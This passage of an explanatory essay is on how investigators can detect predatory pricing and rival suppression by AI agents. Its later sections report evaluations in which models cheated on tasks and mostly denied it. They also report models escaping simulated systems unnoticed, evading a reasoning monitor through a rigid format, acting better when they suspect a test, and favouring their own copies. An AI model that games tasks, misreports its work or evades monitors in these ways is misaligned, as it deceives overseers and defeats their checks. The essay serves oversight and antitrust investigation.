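The measure in *Algorithmic Predation* works similarly but ignores any shortfall after the first rival leaves, which can make unsuccessful predation look profitable. If a new rival arrives in the third period and the agent fights again, its profits are −225, 900, −225 and 900. The measure gives a score of 375, even though the agent has earned 250 less than it would have by sharing the market. In a market that rivals can re-enter, investigators should also report the total difference in profit between fighting and sharing.

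### Retaliation that isn't a strategy

Even a clear pattern of attack after entry can be misleading. In an influential experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two pricing programs learned to keep prices high. When the experimenters forced one program to undercut its rival for one period, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. Many readers interpreted this as learned punishment that would deter cheating.

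Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same result. They then stopped the programs from learning. When they forced one program to raise its price, the other still cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so the recovery could follow any disturbance.

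The apparent punishment also failed to make cheating unprofitable. Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible deviation against each partner and found that it raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, although the one-period undercut in the original test lost money in 92 percent of pairs. High prices persisted because the programs had never tried these deviations. When programs from different training runs met, coordination fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale where 0 represents competitive prices and 1 represents monopoly prices.

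A test for predation needs controls. If an agent cuts its price when a rival enters, testers should also check how it responds to a harmless change, such as a rival raising its price or a shift in demand. If it cuts its price then too, the first cut is weak evidence that it was trying to exclude the rival. Pairing the agent with unfamiliar rivals would show whether it attacks rivals in general or has only adapted to one.

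### Rare attacks and suspicious agents

Simulations can also miss suppression that happens rarely. If an agent locks out its rival in 10 percent of ordinary runs and in 2 percent of runs where a lockout can't benefit the agent, an investigator needs about 140 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If an agent attacked in an average of one in 10,000 runs, an investigator would have a 67 percent chance of seeing no attacks in 4,000 runs.

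A model could try to misbehave too rarely for a test to catch. Anthropic tested a harmless version of this by telling models to take a particular action 1 percent of the time. Mythos 5 and earlier models could take the action at some low rate when they had a random string to base the choice on, or instructions to create one. Without that help, they never took the action in 4,000 attempts. This is reassuring about deliberate rare attacks, but unusual situations that no simulation includes could also lead to rare attacks.

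Agents may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's analysis of its models' internals during behavioral tests. The analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

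Suppose a model never attacks rivals when it suspects a test, but attacks them in 10 percent of other cases. If it suspects a test 43 percent of the time, the investigator will see attacks in only 5.7 percent of runs. The comparison between simulations could also be misleading, because a rival that can never fail may seem artificial and make the model suspect a test more often than an ordinary rival would.

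### Does a model favor its own copies?

A model that reviews other systems' work could hold back rivals just by giving its own copies better grades. Anthropic's self-preference evaluation tests for this. A model reads transcripts in which an AI behaves badly, such as by misleading a user or acting without permission. It grades each transcript twice, once after being told that a copy of Claude produced it and once after being told that another company's model did. Because the transcript is the same, any consistent difference in grades must come from the label.

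Anthropic observed this bias in Claude Opus 4.7 but found no significant bias in Mythos 5. In September 2026, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, but the difference was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

Such a small bias matters mainly when two candidates are close. Suppose a customer uses the model to choose between Claude and an equally good competitor, and the gap between their scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. A bias of 0.1 points would change the winner in about 4 percent of cases. That could be worth a lot of money across the whole market, although the bias in grading bad behavior may not carry over to choosing products.

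The test doesn't show why the grades differ. The grading model may favor its own copies, be biased against other companies' models, or judge in good faith that Claude is more likely to have had a good reason for what it did. Adding transcripts with no label would help. If the unlabeled grades match those for the other company's model, the Claude label is raising grades. If they match Claude's, the other company's label is lowering them.

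A model can also favor a copy of itself in ways other than grading. Anthropic's broader behavioral audit, with about 4,100 investigations of each model, includes a score for unprompted favoritism toward the model itself or its developer. A more direct test of suppression would have a model divide scarce computing time among several agents, then repeat the task with the labels identifying their developers swapped.

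### Logs and stated reasoning

An AI agent's written reasoning can give investigators evidence of motive, which courts rarely get. Tests in 2026 show that this evidence is useful but could easily disappear.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and warned it that the monitor would read its reasoning. The model mentioned the side task in nearly every run anyway, and the monitor caught almost every attempt. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, the model succeeded 14.4 percent of the time. Anthropic then found a prompt that made the model reason in a rigid format with no room to discuss the side task. With that prompt, it succeeded 9.2 percent of the time even though the monitor could read everything it wrote.

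Later models have more control over what they write. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested this ability in models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

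凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Deciding to undercut a competitor takes much less thought than these problems, so a capable model may not need to write such a plan down. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

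Records of a model's actions can also fail to reveal misconduct. AISI asked models to escape from simulated computer systems while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest system, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

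Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI warns that its monitor may have missed some cheating, so its counts are minimums.

A written plan to exclude a rival is therefore still strong evidence, but the absence of one is becoming weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agent is trying to exclude a rival. If such agents reveal their plans in their logs 90 percent of the time, finding no plan there lowers the estimate to about 2 percent. If they reveal them only half the time, the estimate falls only to about 11 percent.

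Monitoring AI agents through their written reasoning will probably get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training helps models reason without writing, while later training by trial and error can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. Comparing how an agent treats vulnerable and invulnerable rivals will then matter more, because this comparison doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

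### False alarms

A rival may fail because its competitor has a better model or lower costs. In a simulation, the test with an invulnerable rival distinguishes this from predation well, since an efficient firm would charge the same price whether or not its rival could be driven out. For a real company, someone has to estimate the price it would charge if its rival were invulnerable, as in Ordover and Willig's test.

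Safety restrictions are harder to tell apart from suppression. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards deliberately block some harmless requests to leave a margin for error. Competitors may run into such filters more often than other customers because of the work they do. Suppose a filter blocks half of all sensitive requests and 1 percent of the rest. If 10 percent of an AI company's requests are sensitive, the filter will block 5.9 percent of all its requests. If 1 percent of a retailer's requests are sensitive, it will block only 1.5 percent. A matched-request audit would show that the filter treats both customers identically, but a comparison of their overall block rates would not.

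Treating all users identically doesn't establish a company's motive if the restricted subject mainly interests competitors. An auditor can then look for requests that involve either danger or competition, but not both. A company concerned only with safety should restrict a dangerous biology question from a hospital, which has no competitive importance, but not a request for help with a rival legal research tool, which poses little danger.

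Conflicting instructions can also lead AI agents to lock each other out, as in Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages. An investigator can test for this by rerunning the same agents with compatible instructions. If the lockouts stop, the conflicting instructions caused them. If they continue, the investigator should check whether the agents are competing for computing time or reacting to interruptions they misunderstand.

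### Suppression that never has to happen

Most of these methods work only when a rival has entered the market. A start-up that never launches because it fears losing its supplier has no account from which to send matched requests. The supplier's logs contain no refusal, and the supplier's staff may have nothing to report.

In a simulation, the investigator can test for deterrence by forcing the rival to enter. Suppose rivals who are free to choose enter in only five of 100 runs, and the incumbent starts a price war each time. The investigator then repeats the 100 runs with entry forced in every one. If the incumbent fights in 90 of them, the threat of a price war probably kept rivals out before. If it fights in only five, they probably stayed out for some other reason, such as the cost of entry.

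Because investigators can't make a real start-up enter a market at a loss to test for deterrence, they can look for events that suddenly make entry easier or a threat weaker, such as an order requiring a supplier to serve its competitors. If several new companies then enter, fear of the supplier may have been keeping them out. Investors' records of rejected projects could help confirm this, because they may give the reason for the rejection.
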